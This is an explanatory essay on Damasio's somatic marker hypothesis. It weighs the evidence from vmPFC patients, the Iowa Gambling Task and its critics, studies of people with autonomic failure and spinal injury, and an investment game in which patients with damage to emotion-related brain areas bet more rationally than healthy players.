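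Damasio's stronger evidence comes from the patients he examined himself. By 1994 he and his colleagues had studied twelve people with damage like EVR's, and he says all of them made poor decisions and had flat emotions.

### How a somatic marker works

Damasio explains this combination with the *somatic marker hypothesis*. A *somatic marker* is a bodily reaction, or the brain's simulation of one, that tags an option as good or bad based on past experience.

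Damasio asks the reader to imagine owning a business and having the chance to meet a client who could bring in a lot of money but is the archenemy of the owner's best friend. An owner relying on explicit reasoning alone would have to estimate how much business the client will bring and when, how likely the friend is to find out, how much the friendship is worth and how quickly the pain of losing it would fade, then compare all of these on a common scale. She would lose track of the earlier estimates long before she finished. Damasio allows that paper and pencil would help, but says the process would still take too long. He suspects that patients with vmPFC damage try to decide in roughly this way.

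In Damasio's theory, other people get help with decisions in five steps. The details of the owner's past in this example are invented, because Damasio gives none.

1. *An outcome produces a bodily state.* Years ago the owner took a job that a friend had been hoping for. The friend stopped speaking to her, and for weeks she felt sick whenever she thought about it.
2. *The brain links that kind of situation with that state.* Damasio thinks the vmPFC is well placed to do this. It receives signals about the outside world and about the condition of the body, and it can set off bodily reactions through deeper parts of the brain.
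3. *A similar option brings the state back.* She pictures her best friend walking past the restaurant while she is having lunch with the client. The vmPFC triggers a faint version of the old sickness, and this is the marker.
4. *The marker changes which options she considers.* It draws her attention to the possible loss, and she may drop the idea of lunch at once. A pleasant marker would have made the idea more attractive.
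5. *She reasons about what is left.* She might talk to her friend first, or send a colleague to meet the client. Comparing two or three such options is something that explicit reasoning can manage.

Markers can also favour an option that is unpleasant now. In another of Damasio's examples, a struggling firm can survive only if everyone accepts lower pay and longer hours. The thought of the later recovery produces a good feeling that outweighs the immediate dislike, and Damasio thinks this is most of what people mean by willpower. Markers can mislead too. The vivid image of a plane crash makes many people more afraid of flying than of driving, although driving is far more dangerous. The patient on the icy road was probably safer without an urge to brake.

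The theory explains two seemingly opposite faults, indecision and rashness. As Dunn and colleagues describe it, a person without markers who faces an uncertain choice will either procrastinate endlessly or pick an option that other people would have dismissed at once. EVR procrastinated over his documents and chose a business partner whom others would have rejected. This supports the theory, but a theory that allows for both faults is harder to disprove unless it also predicts when each will occur.

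Damasio refines the claim about the body in two ways. First, he thinks that the body itself often takes no part in the reaction. In what he calls the *as-if* loop, the vmPFC and the amygdala, a deeper structure involved in emotional reactions, make the body-sensing areas of the cortex behave as if signals were arriving from a churning stomach. He says in an interview (Johnson 2004, *Thinking Faster*) that such a simulation can take a tenth of a second, whereas the route through the body may take more than a second. Second, he holds that markers can work unnoticed, by making a person slightly more inclined to approach or avoid something. He compares this with bumblebees, which learn after as few as three visits which colour of flower is likely to hold nectar, presumably without gut feelings about it.

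These additions make the hypothesis easier to believe, but they weaken its support for the view that good choice needs a reacting body. If a pattern of activity in the cortex can replace the churning stomach, only the brain's signal is necessary at the moment of choice. That signal may not need to represent a body at all, since a plain tag meaning "this went badly last time" would seem to have the same effect. Damasio would answer that something can go badly for an organism only in terms of pain, pleasure and survival. On his account, all markers grow out of these inborn bodily preferences, and the as-if loop develops only after years of real bodily reactions. This account of where human values come from could be true even if some other kind of agent got its tags in a different way.

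### Two hypotheses under one name

Damasio's book describes what somatic markers do in two ways. In one passage he says they "probably increase the accuracy and efficiency of the decision process". Later he argues that choosing requires ranking options, that ranking requires criteria, and that somatic markers provide the criteria. This argument seems to imply that a person with no markers could not choose at all.

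Colombetti (2008) separates these ideas in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*. On the general reading, preferences in the brain consist of bodily states, and nobody can make any decision without those states. On the specific reading, bodily states only help people foresee the long-term results of their options. The specific reading adds a bodily mechanism to the guidance claim. The general reading goes much further, because it makes the body part of having any preference.

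EVR's bankruptcy fits the specific reading well, since he pursued something attractive and gave too little weight to its consequences. The half hour with the appointment book looks more like evidence for the general reading, because the man could not choose even though little was at stake in the long term.

But these patients make choices all the time. The man with the appointment book had decided to drive to the laboratory, and on the ice he decided how to steer. EVR chose a business partner, though badly. If they had no markers, the general reading is false. A defender could say that some of their bodily signals survived the damage, as the normal response to loud noises suggests. But if defenders treat every successful choice as proof that a marker survived, no patient could ever be evidence against the theory. Colombetti similarly complains that it is unclear what evidence could show the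 general reading to be false.

Colombetti thinks neither reading has adequate support. According to Dunn and colleagues, the main evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that Damasio's group designed to imitate uncertain real-life choices. Colombetti argues that the game is a poor test of the specific reading and that its results do not support the general one.

### Does the damage show that emotion is necessary?

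Even if damage to the vmPFC always flattened emotion and spoiled decisions, it wouldn't follow that the flat emotion spoils the decisions. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, in *Damasio's Error*, compares the argument with a proof that cars need working horns. Damage to the battery silences the horn and stops the car from starting, but a car with no horn still starts. Sloman says that he first published this criticism in 1998 and 1999, and that even people who had read it went on citing Damasio's argument with approval. He suspects that they wanted the conclusion to be true.

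This is plainly right as a point of logic, and it also matters in practice because the vmPFC may well do several jobs. *Impairment of Social Perception Associated With Lesions of the Prefrontal Cortex* lists rival explanations for the strange social behaviour of patients with damage in this region. They may be unable to change their behaviour when it is no longer rewarded, to work out what other people are thinking, or to use what they know about social life. A patient with any of these problems could make terrible decisions, and his flat emotions might be a separate result of the same injury.

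Sloman's second objection doesn't depend on brain damage. He says people often settle a conflict between two motives coldly, by following a preference or a principle they have learnt. Damasio can partly accept this, since his covert markers need not feel like anything. But he would have to say that cold decisions still involve a bodily signal or a simulation of one, which is difficult to check by introspection.

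Damasio writes that finding the two impairments together suggested to him that feeling was part of the machinery of reason, and that he then turned this clue into a hypothesis to test. He does not present the argument as a proof. Finding the same two problems in twelve patients adds little support, because they all had damage in the same region, and that damage could have caused both problems without one causing the other.

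His best reply is that damage elsewhere in the brain has the same effect. In the interview with Johnson, he names two other areas, the amygdala and the part of the right hemisphere that receives information from the body, where damage is followed by normal test scores, flattened emotion and a life that falls apart. Both are some distance from the vmPFC, but on Damasio's theory all three areas help to produce or sense emotional states of the body. If emotion and decision-making only happened to share some tissue in the frontal lobes, there would be no reason to expect damage to these other areas to impair both. The pattern therefore suggests that emotion itself may matter to decision-making.

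This makes the hypothesis more likely, but Sloman could still argue that the three areas may belong to a single network that supports emotion and choice separately, just as a car's electrical system serves many parts of the car. The evidence from patients with damage on the right side is also harder to interpret because, according to Damasio, they have other serious problems, such as paralysis or disturbed sensation.

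Damasio's account of his method describes a kind of evidence that could be stronger. Neuropsychologists try to show that two abilities are separate by finding one patient who has lost the first and kept the second, and another with the reverse pattern. A person with very weak bodily signals who decides well would be a serious problem for Damasio's hypothesis, at least for its claim about the body. A person with normal emotions who decides badly would not count against the hypothesis, since Damasio says that markers are not enough for good decisions without logic, attention and memory.

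## The Iowa Gambling Task

Ordinary tests missed EVR's problems, so Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed one closer to the situations in which he failed. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws cards from four decks and has to learn from gains and losses which decks are worth playing. Healthy players seemed to start sweating when about to draw from risky decks, and to start avoiding those decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. These results became the main experimental support for the somatic marker hypothesis.

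### The four decks

In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave each player a $2,000 loan in play money and four decks that looked the same. They asked the player to make as much profit as possible, turning one card at a time and switching decks at will. They didn't say the game would stop after 100 cards. Every card won money, but some also carried a penalty, which the player discovered only on turning them over.

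| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | $250 loss |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | $250 loss |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | $250 gain |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | $250 gain |

Ten cards from deck A or B win $1,000 and lose $1,250, an average loss of $25 a card. Ten cards from deck C or D win only $500 but lose $250, an average gain of $25 a card. The frequency of the penalties doesn't affect these totals.

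According to Dunn and colleagues, players learn from the instructions that some decks are worse than others and that they must avoid the worst ones to do well. Without this hint, a sensible person might decide the game was all luck.

Bechara and his colleagues thought nobody could calculate the exact value of the decks while playing. They asked healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and none of them could give net figures for the decks. Players must therefore rely on rough estimates, as people do when they choose a business partner, but those estimates aren't necessarily feelings.

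### How a simple learner would play

Consider a program that remembers only the average net result of each deck so far and how many cards it has turned there. After the *n*th card from a deck, it updates the average like this:

new average = old average + (latest result − old average) / *n*

The program tries each deck once and then always takes the deck with the highest average so far. If none of the first four cards carries a penalty, A and B average $100 and C and D average $50, so the program next picks A or B. Suppose it picks A and wins another $100, then draws a third card from A that wins $100 but carries a $250 penalty. Its average for A drops to about $17, and it switches to B.

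B is more misleading because its first penalty comes only after nine cards that each win $100 and lose nothing, as Maia and McClelland (2004) point out in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*. Until then its average stays at $100, which C and D can't match because they never pay more than $50. The tenth card wins $100 and costs $1,250, a net loss of $1,150, so the average falls to 100 + (−1,150 − 100) / 10 = −$25. By now the program has turned 15 cards, 13 of them from the bad decks, and it moves to C and D. Their averages fall towards $25 as the penalties arrive. The program may return to A after a bad run from C or D, but drawing more cards from A will lower that average too.

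So the early wins delay the program only briefly. If it went back to B to test it again, it would have to draw seven more cards without a penalty to raise B's average above $25.

A program that gave much more weight to recent cards than to old ones would be easier to mislead. Suppose it moves its estimate halfway towards each new result. The big loss takes its estimate for B from $100 to −$525, far below the −$25. But after four more cards without a loss, the estimate is back up to about $61, which is more than C or D ever pays. This program would avoid B for a while after each big loss and then prefer it again.

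These running estimates are quick evaluative signals that don't require a body, like a chess program's score. But most people don't keep four running averages in their heads, so they may well use a bodily signal instead, and the Iowa group set out to measure it.

### What the patients did

The 1994 experiment compared 44 healthy people with EVR and six other patients who had vmPFC damage and a record of bad decisions. The healthy players tried all the decks, went back to A and B for a while, then moved to C and D and only occasionally returned to A and B. EVR began in much the same way and took several cards from C and D, but then went back to A and B more and more, as did the other six patients. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played as well as the healthy group, although several had memory problems.

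EVR played the game again after a month, once more a day later, and a fourth time after six months. He never improved, although the five healthy people who repeated the game did.

Bechara and his colleagues considered whether the patients chose badly because they were too attracted by wins, too little bothered by losses, or unresponsive to the future in general. To tell these explanations apart, they tried a version of the task in which the better decks carry heavy immediate penalties and even larger delayed rewards. Someone with either of the first two problems should do well on this version, but the patients again chose badly. The group concluded that the patients suffer from "myopia" for the future and act on immediate prospects, whether good or bad.

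Maia and McClelland object that the original game doesn't test foresight. When a player turns a card, the win and any penalty arrive together, so taking a card from B now does not cause a loss 20 cards later. A player who cared only about the next card should still prefer D to B, because the next card is worth an average of $25 from D and −$25 from B. Players need to learn from past cards, which is different from caring about distant consequences. This objection seems correct, and it weakens the comparison with EVR's bankruptcy, where the attractive part came first and the losses came later.

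### Sweating before the hunch

The Iowa group next measured skin conductance during the game. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared seven patients with prefrontal damage and 12 healthy people. Both groups responded after winning or losing money. With experience, the healthy players also began to respond before they turned a card, and more strongly before a card from deck A or B. The patients never developed these anticipatory responses.

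To find out whether the sweating came before understanding, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, tested ten healthy people and six patients. They stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten, and asked each player to say everything they knew about what was going on and how they felt about the game. They sorted the answers into periods:

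- *Pre-hunch*: the player has met some penalties but has no idea what is going on. On average this began at about card 10.
- *Hunch*: the player likes or dislikes certain decks and guesses which are risky. This began at about card 50.
- *Conceptual*: the player can say which decks are good and bad, and why. This began at about card 80.

The healthy players began to show anticipatory responses and to prefer decks C and D in the pre-hunch period. Three of the ten never reached the conceptual period but still played well. Three of the six patients reached it but kept choosing the bad decks, without any anticipatory response. The group concluded that unconscious bodily signals guide people before knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without those signals.

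The patients' results are more interesting because, like EVR, they seemed unable to act on what they knew. But there were only three of them, and they had all lost the same part of the brain. The evidence for unconscious guidance is even weaker. Maia and McClelland note that the healthy players' preference for the good decks in the pre-hunch period was not statistically significant.

### How much did the players know?

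Broad questions often miss what people know, because people forget to mention things or keep quiet about what they aren't sure of. Maia and McClelland therefore repeated the experiment with 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Half answered the original questions, and the other half filled in a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. It asked them to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and name the deck they would pick if they could use only one for the rest of the game.

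The researchers also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks with the best average in that player's own experience. Early on, the cards already turned make A and B look like the best decks, so it makes little sense to call a player foolish for choosing them.

With the original questions, the researchers got much the same results as the Iowa group. With the questionnaire, most players could identify one of their two best decks every time they were asked, starting at card 20. A random guess would be right half the time, so that alone isn't impressive. But among the players who were choosing well, nearly all gave the right answer. On the rating question, there were only four exceptions in the whole game. Two came from a man who seems to have given up after his second $1,250 loss and picked decks at random, and the other two came early, when a good choice could easily have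 been luck. Players were better at saying which decks were good than at sticking to them.

Maia and McClelland acknowledge that their experiment shows people had enough conscious knowledge to account for their good play, but not that they used it. They also mention features of the game that favour explicit reasoning, such as unlimited time and outcomes given in plain numbers. Decisions in life rarely come with either, so unconscious signals might matter more outside the game.

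In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that Maia and McClelland had attacked the wrong claim. The somatic marker hypothesis, they wrote, is that emotional signals help people decide, whether or not people are aware of the signals or of the facts about the decks. They welcomed the finding that people can know the right strategy and not follow it, since a missing emotional signal could explain why. They added that the hypothesis came from studies of patients and had never depended on the game.

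This is a fair account of Damasio's book, but the reply makes the hypothesis largely independent of the order of events, which was the most striking result of the 1997 paper. *Factors affecting learning and decision-making in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a doctoral thesis by Fernie (2007), provides evidence against that order. Fernie found no bodily influence before players had enough explicit knowledge to guide them, and some signs that the knowledge came first.

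The Iowa group also reasonably asked why, if sweating is only a result of knowing which decks are bad, the patients who knew this didn't sweat. Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the damage might disconnect knowledge from both action and the sweat glands. The patients would then choose badly and not sweat, even if sweating plays no part in anyone's choices. The experiment can't rule out this explanation, which follows the same reasoning as Sloman's example of the car with the dead battery.

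### The trouble with a good start

The patients' choices have another possible explanation. The first nine cards in deck B carry no losses, so everyone who plays the game first learns that the $100 decks are good and then has to unlearn it. Perhaps the patients can learn from gains and losses but find it hard to reverse what they have learned.

Edmund Rolls and colleagues had found this problem in a much simpler task in 1994. One of two patterns appeared on a touch screen. Touching one won a point and touching the other lost a point, until the experimenters reversed the rule without warning. Patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes could report that the rule had changed, yet kept touching the old pattern. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah later found the same difficulty in patients whose damage was confined to the vmPFC. These patients learned the first rule as well as anyone.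 In both studies, the people who had more trouble with the reversal also had more trouble in daily life.

Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, applied this idea to the card game. They reordered the cards so that A and B no longer looked good at the beginning. In this version, the vmPFC patients played about as well as healthy people.

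This result is probably the most damaging to the Iowa group's interpretation. The gains and losses in the reordered game are still uncertain and too complicated to add up in one's head, and players still do better by giving up $100 wins for $50 wins. If patients without somatic markers couldn't handle that kind of choice, they should have failed the reordered game too.

The Iowa group had heard the general argument about reversal before their 2005 reply. They answered that patients do leave a bad deck after a big loss, as other people do, but come back sooner and more often. They also cited work by Julie Stout, who fitted a mathematical model of learning to the patients' choices and found that patients relied more on the latest result than on the whole history of the game. The program with a short memory behaves the same way. But such a program should go on forgetting its losses however the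 cards are arranged, so it is hard to see why changing their order would cure the problem.

They also pointed out that many vmPFC patients excel at the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the rule also changes. This is a real problem for the view that these patients can't adapt to any change. But the changes may differ in kind. When the sorting rule changes, the old answer soon turns out to be wrong. After its first penalty, deck B goes back to paying $100 on most cards, so patients have many more reasons to return to it.

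Their last answer was that stopping a habit requires a "stop" signal, which is itself emotional and therefore a somatic marker. That could be true, but the group would need separate evidence that the signal comes from the body or from a simulation of it.

Fellows and Farah also found that people with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes play the original game badly, and reversal problems didn't explain this. The Iowa group accepted the finding and attributed it to poor working memory, which means trouble holding information in mind for a short time. So a low score doesn't show that someone has lost their emotional signals, since people can do badly for other reasons.

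### What does the sweat track?

Even in healthy players, it isn't clear what triggers the anticipatory responses. The bad decks lose money in the long run, but their results also vary more. Ten cards from deck B, a bad deck, give nine gains of $100 and one net loss of $1,150, for a standard deviation of $375. The standard deviation for ten cards from deck D, a good deck, is $75. A player might sweat before turning a card from B simply because a lot of money is at stake.

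In 2002, Tomb and colleagues separated the two possibilities by making the good decks the volatile ones. Players sweated more before taking a card from the *good* decks, and they still preferred those decks. The Iowa group replied that the sweating might have been a positive marker in the new game and a negative one in the old one. Skin conductance measures arousal, which can come from either dread or eager anticipation, so this is possible. But as Maia and McClelland say, people can't use a signal to choose between good and bad options if it is the same for both. They would need some further bodily signal that differed between the options, and in 2004 Maia and McClelland knew of no evidence for one.

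Some healthy people also play as badly as the patients while sweating normally. *Does autonomic arousal distinguish good and bad decision-making?*, by Jenkinson, Baker and colleagues, reports that this was true of 20 to 37 percent of healthy players in the Iowa group's own studies. The Iowa group suggested that these people like risk and overrule their markers. When Jenkinson and colleagues tested 41 healthy students and other young adults, they found no robust difference in skin conductance between good and bad players. The good players did sweat slightly more before choosing from the bad decks when they played for pretend money, but not when they played with real banknotes, which they couldn't keep.

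Other laboratories found more support for the hypothesis, so the overall picture depends on averaging. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) covered 20 studies with 1,364 healthy people. In the 15 studies that allowed a comparison, the correlation between anticipatory sweat responses and success in the game was 0.22, which corresponds to about 5 percent of the variation in how well people play. In the eight studies that compared responses to the good and bad decks, the effect was only 0.10, or about 1 percent of the variation.

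Simonovic and colleagues regard both results as support for the somatic marker hypothesis, but they doubt the results' reliability. Studies that found no effect probably went unpublished more often, which would inflate the averages. Half of the studies changed the game or didn't describe their procedure in enough detail, and none reported working out beforehand how many players it needed. A correlation also doesn't show what causes what, and understanding the game better may make people more nervous about deck B.

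Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, partly blame unsuitable statistics for the conflicting results. Each player makes 100 linked choices, and the hypothesis is about whether a response before one card affects that choice. A single average for each player can hide such an effect or create the appearance of one. They propose analysing the choices one by one while allowing for differences between people.

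### Balloons, and players who tried to lose

In January 2017, the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* published *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test* (Jarrett, 2017). For the test, Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow asked people to pump up a balloon on a screen instead of playing a card game. Each pump earned points that players could bank and later exchange for cash, but they lost any points they hadn't banked if the balloon burst. Wright and Rakow measured the sweat on two fingers in three studies with dozens of people.

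Players sweated more when a balloon burst, as the hypothesis predicts for a bad outcome. But how much they were sweating at a given moment was unrelated to whether they then pumped again or banked their points, so the bodily response did not seem to guide their decisions as Damasio proposed. Jarrett cautions that one set of studies can't refute the theory, and notes that nearly all the evidence for it had come from a single game.

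In *Go for broke*, Wright, Rakow and Russo (2017) used the original decks but told players to *lose* as much money as possible, which made A and B the right decks to choose and C and D the wrong ones. If anticipatory sweating is a response to options that are bad for the player's goal, players should now sweat more before choosing from C and D. If it is a response to volatility, they should still sweat more before choosing from A and B.

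People learned to lose as well as to win. Their skin conductance before a choice varied somewhat during the game, but Wright and colleagues found no consistent link between it and choosing the wrong decks. Their method accounts for repeated choices by the same person, so the complaint about crude averages applies less here. The result also does not clearly support the idea that sweating marks volatility.

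People usually like winning money, yet after a single instruction the players treated a $1,250 penalty as a success and looked for more. Their ability to evaluate decks quickly was not tied to one goal. This is a mild example of a changed goal, since the money was part of a game and the players presumably wanted to do what the experimenter asked.

*Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reported two later experiments, with similarly mixed results even for the responses that follow an outcome. In the 100-choice experiment, players sweated more after losses, but the effect vanished once the researchers controlled for how far the game had gone. In the 200-choice experiment, players sweated more after gains, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

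### Choosing between colours, foods and chocolate bars

Producing gut feelings about risky decks may not be the vmPFC's main role. To look for another, Fellows and Farah studied choices that involve no gambling and nothing to learn. In 2007, they asked people to choose between two famous people, two colours or two foods. According to Henri-Bhargava and colleagues (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed*, patients with vmPFC damage contradicted themselves more often than other people did. A patient might choose blue over green and green over red, but then red over blue. Patients with frontal damage elsewhere didn't contradict themselves more often. A later study by the same laboratory, using real foods, also found that vmPFC patients chose less consistently.

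These patients' circular choices may mean that they have no coherent preferences, which would fit Damasio's broader suggestion that markers supply the criteria for ranking options. But the circles could also come from weak preferences that waver. If someone prefers blue to red on most days, but only slightly, and an experimenter asks about each pair only once, a passing change of mind is enough to produce a circle.

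Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested this by comparing 13 people with vmPFC damage, ten with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people. Each person chose between pairs of artworks, chocolate brands and gambles. Each category had five items, which make ten pairs, and each pair came up 15 times. The researchers then asked whether the choices could come from someone who always follows a consistent ranking, but whose ranking shifts a little from one occasion to the next.

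The choices of all 13 vmPFC patients fitted that description in every category. The only people who clearly failed were healthy people and one person with other frontal damage. However, the patients' preferences were more variable. In a separate set of choices that each came up only once, about 10 percent of the vmPFC patients' choices formed circles, compared with about 9 percent for the group with other frontal damage and about 6 percent for the healthy group. The problem may therefore not be as specific to the vmPFC as Fellows and Farah had thought.

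The patients weren't slow to choose, either. When they chose the item they usually liked less, they took 4.8 seconds on average, while healthy people took 6.4. Messimeris and colleagues likewise describe the inconsistencies after vmPFC damage as small and say that patients still decide readily. The man who spent half an hour choosing between two appointment dates had far more trouble. Perhaps his difficulty appears only when the options are more complex than chocolate bars, or perhaps it had another cause. Either way, vmPFC damage doesn't generally leave people unable to choose.

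The damage sometimes improves decisions. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) studied 17 people with damage to the inner surface of one frontal lobe and one rare patient with vmPFC damage on both sides. Participants had to learn which of two options won more often and then bet on the result. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, although it was irrelevant. The patients did this less and bet more rationally. The Iowa group had already acknowledged in 2005 that patients without normal emotional reactions do better than other people on certain tasks, which Damasio's theory allows.

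The vmPFC therefore seems to matter for learning what things are worth, updating those values when they change, and comparing them reliably. Someone bad at all three could easily stay with a failing business partner. This supports the guidance claim, provided "quick evaluative signals" can mean values stored and updated in the brain.

The game gives much less support to the body claim. A defender can say that sweaty fingers are a crude measure of what the body is doing, and that Damasio's as-if loop would leave no trace on the skin. That defence is reasonable, but it also means that dry fingers can't show that a patient lacks markers, and the patients' dry fingers were the main bodily evidence from the game. Studying people whose brains receive less feedback from the body is a more direct test.

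## People with weak bodily signals or little emotion who choose well

Two medical conditions reduce the signals that reach the brain from the body without directly injuring the frontal lobes. If people need those signals to choose well, patients with either condition should choose badly.

### Autonomic failure and spinal injury

*Pure autonomic failure* is a disease in which the nerves that control the heart, sweat glands and other automatic functions degenerate. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Pure Autonomic Failure*, it begins in middle or late life, and patients usually first see a doctor because their blood pressure drops when they stand up. The damage also weakens the racing heart and sweating palms that normally accompany a threat. Someone with this disease can still learn that deck B is dangerous, even though the bodily reactions that could serve as a warning are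 much weaker.

In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004), Heims and colleagues gave the Iowa Gambling Task to six of these patients and a healthy comparison group. The patients showed no impairment, and according to Dunn and colleagues, they chose the good decks significantly more often than the healthy players did. A study of only six patients could easily miss a real impairment, but its small size doesn't readily explain why patients would do better than healthy players.

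The patients were also as good as healthy people at recognising facial expressions and working out what others were thinking. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions to people, and the researchers wanted further evidence before relying on that result.

The disease can affect thinking in other ways. Heims, Martin and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive functioning in orthostatic hypotension due to pure autonomic failure*, found cognitive problems in six of 14 patients, most often with speed and attention or with planning and control. They suspect the cause is low blood pressure reducing blood flow to the brain, but say that missing bodily arousal may contribute. So the body may help people think in ways other than tagging particular options as good or bad.

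North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, tested 20 people on a card game. All had a complete injury at the sixth vertebra of the neck, which blocks signals going up the spinal cord from most of the body. Damasio had written that even this partial blocking changes a person's state of mind, so North and O'Carroll predicted riskier play. But the patients' choice of cards and final winnings did not differ significantly from those of 20 healthy people of similar age and education. There may still be a difference too small for groups of this size to reveal.

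Weaker evidence suggests that bodily signals do help people choose well. Dunn and colleagues mention a study in which 20 people with damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord played slightly worse than healthy people, but by 2006 it had appeared only in conference abstracts. In another experiment, epilepsy patients played with and without covert stimulation of the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart and gut to the brain. They improved during the game only with the stimulation, but their overall results were no better. In *Higher Autonomic Activation Predicts Better Performance in Iowa Gambling Task*, Drucaroff, Kievit and colleagues measured 18 healthy people at rest and found that those with more autonomic activity played better. This could mean that bodily signals help, or that healthier or more alert people have an advantage.

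Dunn and colleagues describe a patient, RMB, with the opposite pattern. RMB had damage to the inner part of the left frontal lobe and played the card game badly, but reacted normally to emotional pictures. Damasio never said that emotion was enough for good decisions, so RMB alone doesn't refute him. But together with the autonomic patients, this case suggests that people can play the game well with weak bodily reactions and badly with normal ones.

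### Does the simulated route leave anything to test?

One reply from defenders of the somatic marker hypothesis is that each group lost only some of the routes from body to brain. People with autonomic failure still receive signals from their muscles, and people with spinal injuries still receive them through the vagus nerve, the nerves of the face, and hormones in the blood. This is a reasonable point, since the remaining routes could still carry enough information to guide choices.

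The other reply is that the brain can simulate a bodily reaction through Damasio's as-if loop. Heims and colleagues suggest that patients who fall ill late in life may rely on habits and simulations they developed while their bodies worked normally. Dunn and colleagues make a similar suggestion about patients with spinal injuries, and add that these patients might have played worse if tested soon after the injury.

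Some evidence goes against this explanation for the autonomic patients. In 2003, Critchley and colleagues scanned 15 people with the disease and found less grey matter in the insula and anterior cingulate, two areas that help the brain represent and regulate the body. If the simulation depends on those areas, it should be impaired too, although an area can shrink somewhat and still work.

Dunn and colleagues argue that these replies make the hypothesis almost impossible to disprove. Nobody is likely to find a patient who has lost both the simulation and every route from the body but can still play the card game. In 2004 Antoine Bechara, who devised the task with Damasio, proposed that the real body takes part when outcomes are uncertain and that the simulation is enough when they are predictable. This rule would make the hypothesis easier to test, but the Iowa group designed the card game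 to be uncertain, so by Bechara's rule the autonomic patients should have struggled.

The simulated route, or as-if loop, can be tested to some extent. If it runs through the parts of the cortex that sense the body, damage there should impair decisions even when the body is healthy, and Damasio says it does. People who had never had normal bodily reactions would be a stronger test. On Damasio's account, the as-if loop develops from years of real reactions, so these people shouldn't have one. If they still chose well, it would be hard to explain how.

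The results so far count against the idea that the heart and sweat glands must react at the moment of choice, but they don't rule out that people learn their quick evaluations through years of living in a body.

### An investment game that rewards indifference to losses

Most people turn down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $150, although accepting such bets repeatedly would make them money. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether people with damage to emotion-related parts of the brain would do better with such bets.

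Each player began with $20 in play money and knew that they would receive a gift certificate for whatever was left. In each of 20 rounds, the player could keep $1 or invest it. If they invested, the experimenter took the dollar and tossed a coin. Heads paid nothing and tails paid $2.50, so the expected value of investing was:

½ × $0 + ½ × $2.50 = $1.25

Investing a dollar returns 25 cents more, on average, than keeping it. A player who always invested would finish with $25 on average, while one who never invested would finish with exactly $20. Eight wins out of 20 would be enough to get the $20 back, and the chance of winning fewer than eight is only about 13 percent.

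Shiv and colleagues studied 15 patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes (eight people), the amygdala (three), or areas on the right side of the brain that sense the body (four). All 15 had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. The researchers compared them with 19 healthy people and seven patients with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes.

| Group | Rounds invested | Invested after a loss | Invested after a win | Average final amount |
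|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotion-related areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| Healthy | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |
| Other frontal damage | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |

The final amounts exaggerate the differences in skill, because they also depend on luck with the coin. With average luck, the patients with damage to emotion-related areas would have ended with about $24.20 at the rate they invested, the healthy group with about $22.90, and the remaining group with about $23.00. The rates of investing are better evidence of skill, and the first group clearly did best by that measure.

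Those patients invested about equally often after a win and after a loss, which is sensible because the last toss doesn't affect the next one. Healthy players became much more cautious after a loss. Shiv and colleagues attribute this to emotional reactions, but a mistake in arithmetic could also explain it. A player might subtract the $1 stake from the $2.50 prize and then halve the result, wrongly concluding that investing is worth only 75 cents. Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara (2005), in *The dark side of emotion in decision-making*, reply that anyone who made this mistake would have avoided investing from the start. The typical healthy player invested in 80 percent of the first five rounds and only 40 percent of the last five.

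In the investment game, patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes invested in 79.8 percent of rounds after a loss and 79.1 percent after a win. This steadiness is a little surprising, because in Julie Stout's model of the card game, patients with vmPFC damage seemed to give too *much* weight to the latest result. Perhaps they can ignore a result when the rules make it irrelevant, but go wrong when they have to learn from it. A lack of fear of losses doesn't by itself explain both findings.

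The same readiness to keep betting could lose someone money in a game with worse odds. If tails paid $1.50 instead of $2.50, each $1 investment would return only 75 cents on average. A person who still invested in 84 percent of rounds would finish with about $15.80 on average, compared with about $17.10 for someone who invested in 58 percent. The patients might well stop investing if the experimenter told them these odds. But in the card game, nobody told them the odds, and they kept returning to decks that lost money.

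This disposition can also harm people in daily life. Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara gave the investment game to 32 people who were finishing treatment for dependence on alcohol, cocaine or methamphetamine. This group invested in 80.9 percent of rounds and also earned more than the healthy players. Loewenstein told Discover that the stock market rewards risk-taking, but that in other situations people who take risks can lose their jobs and families.

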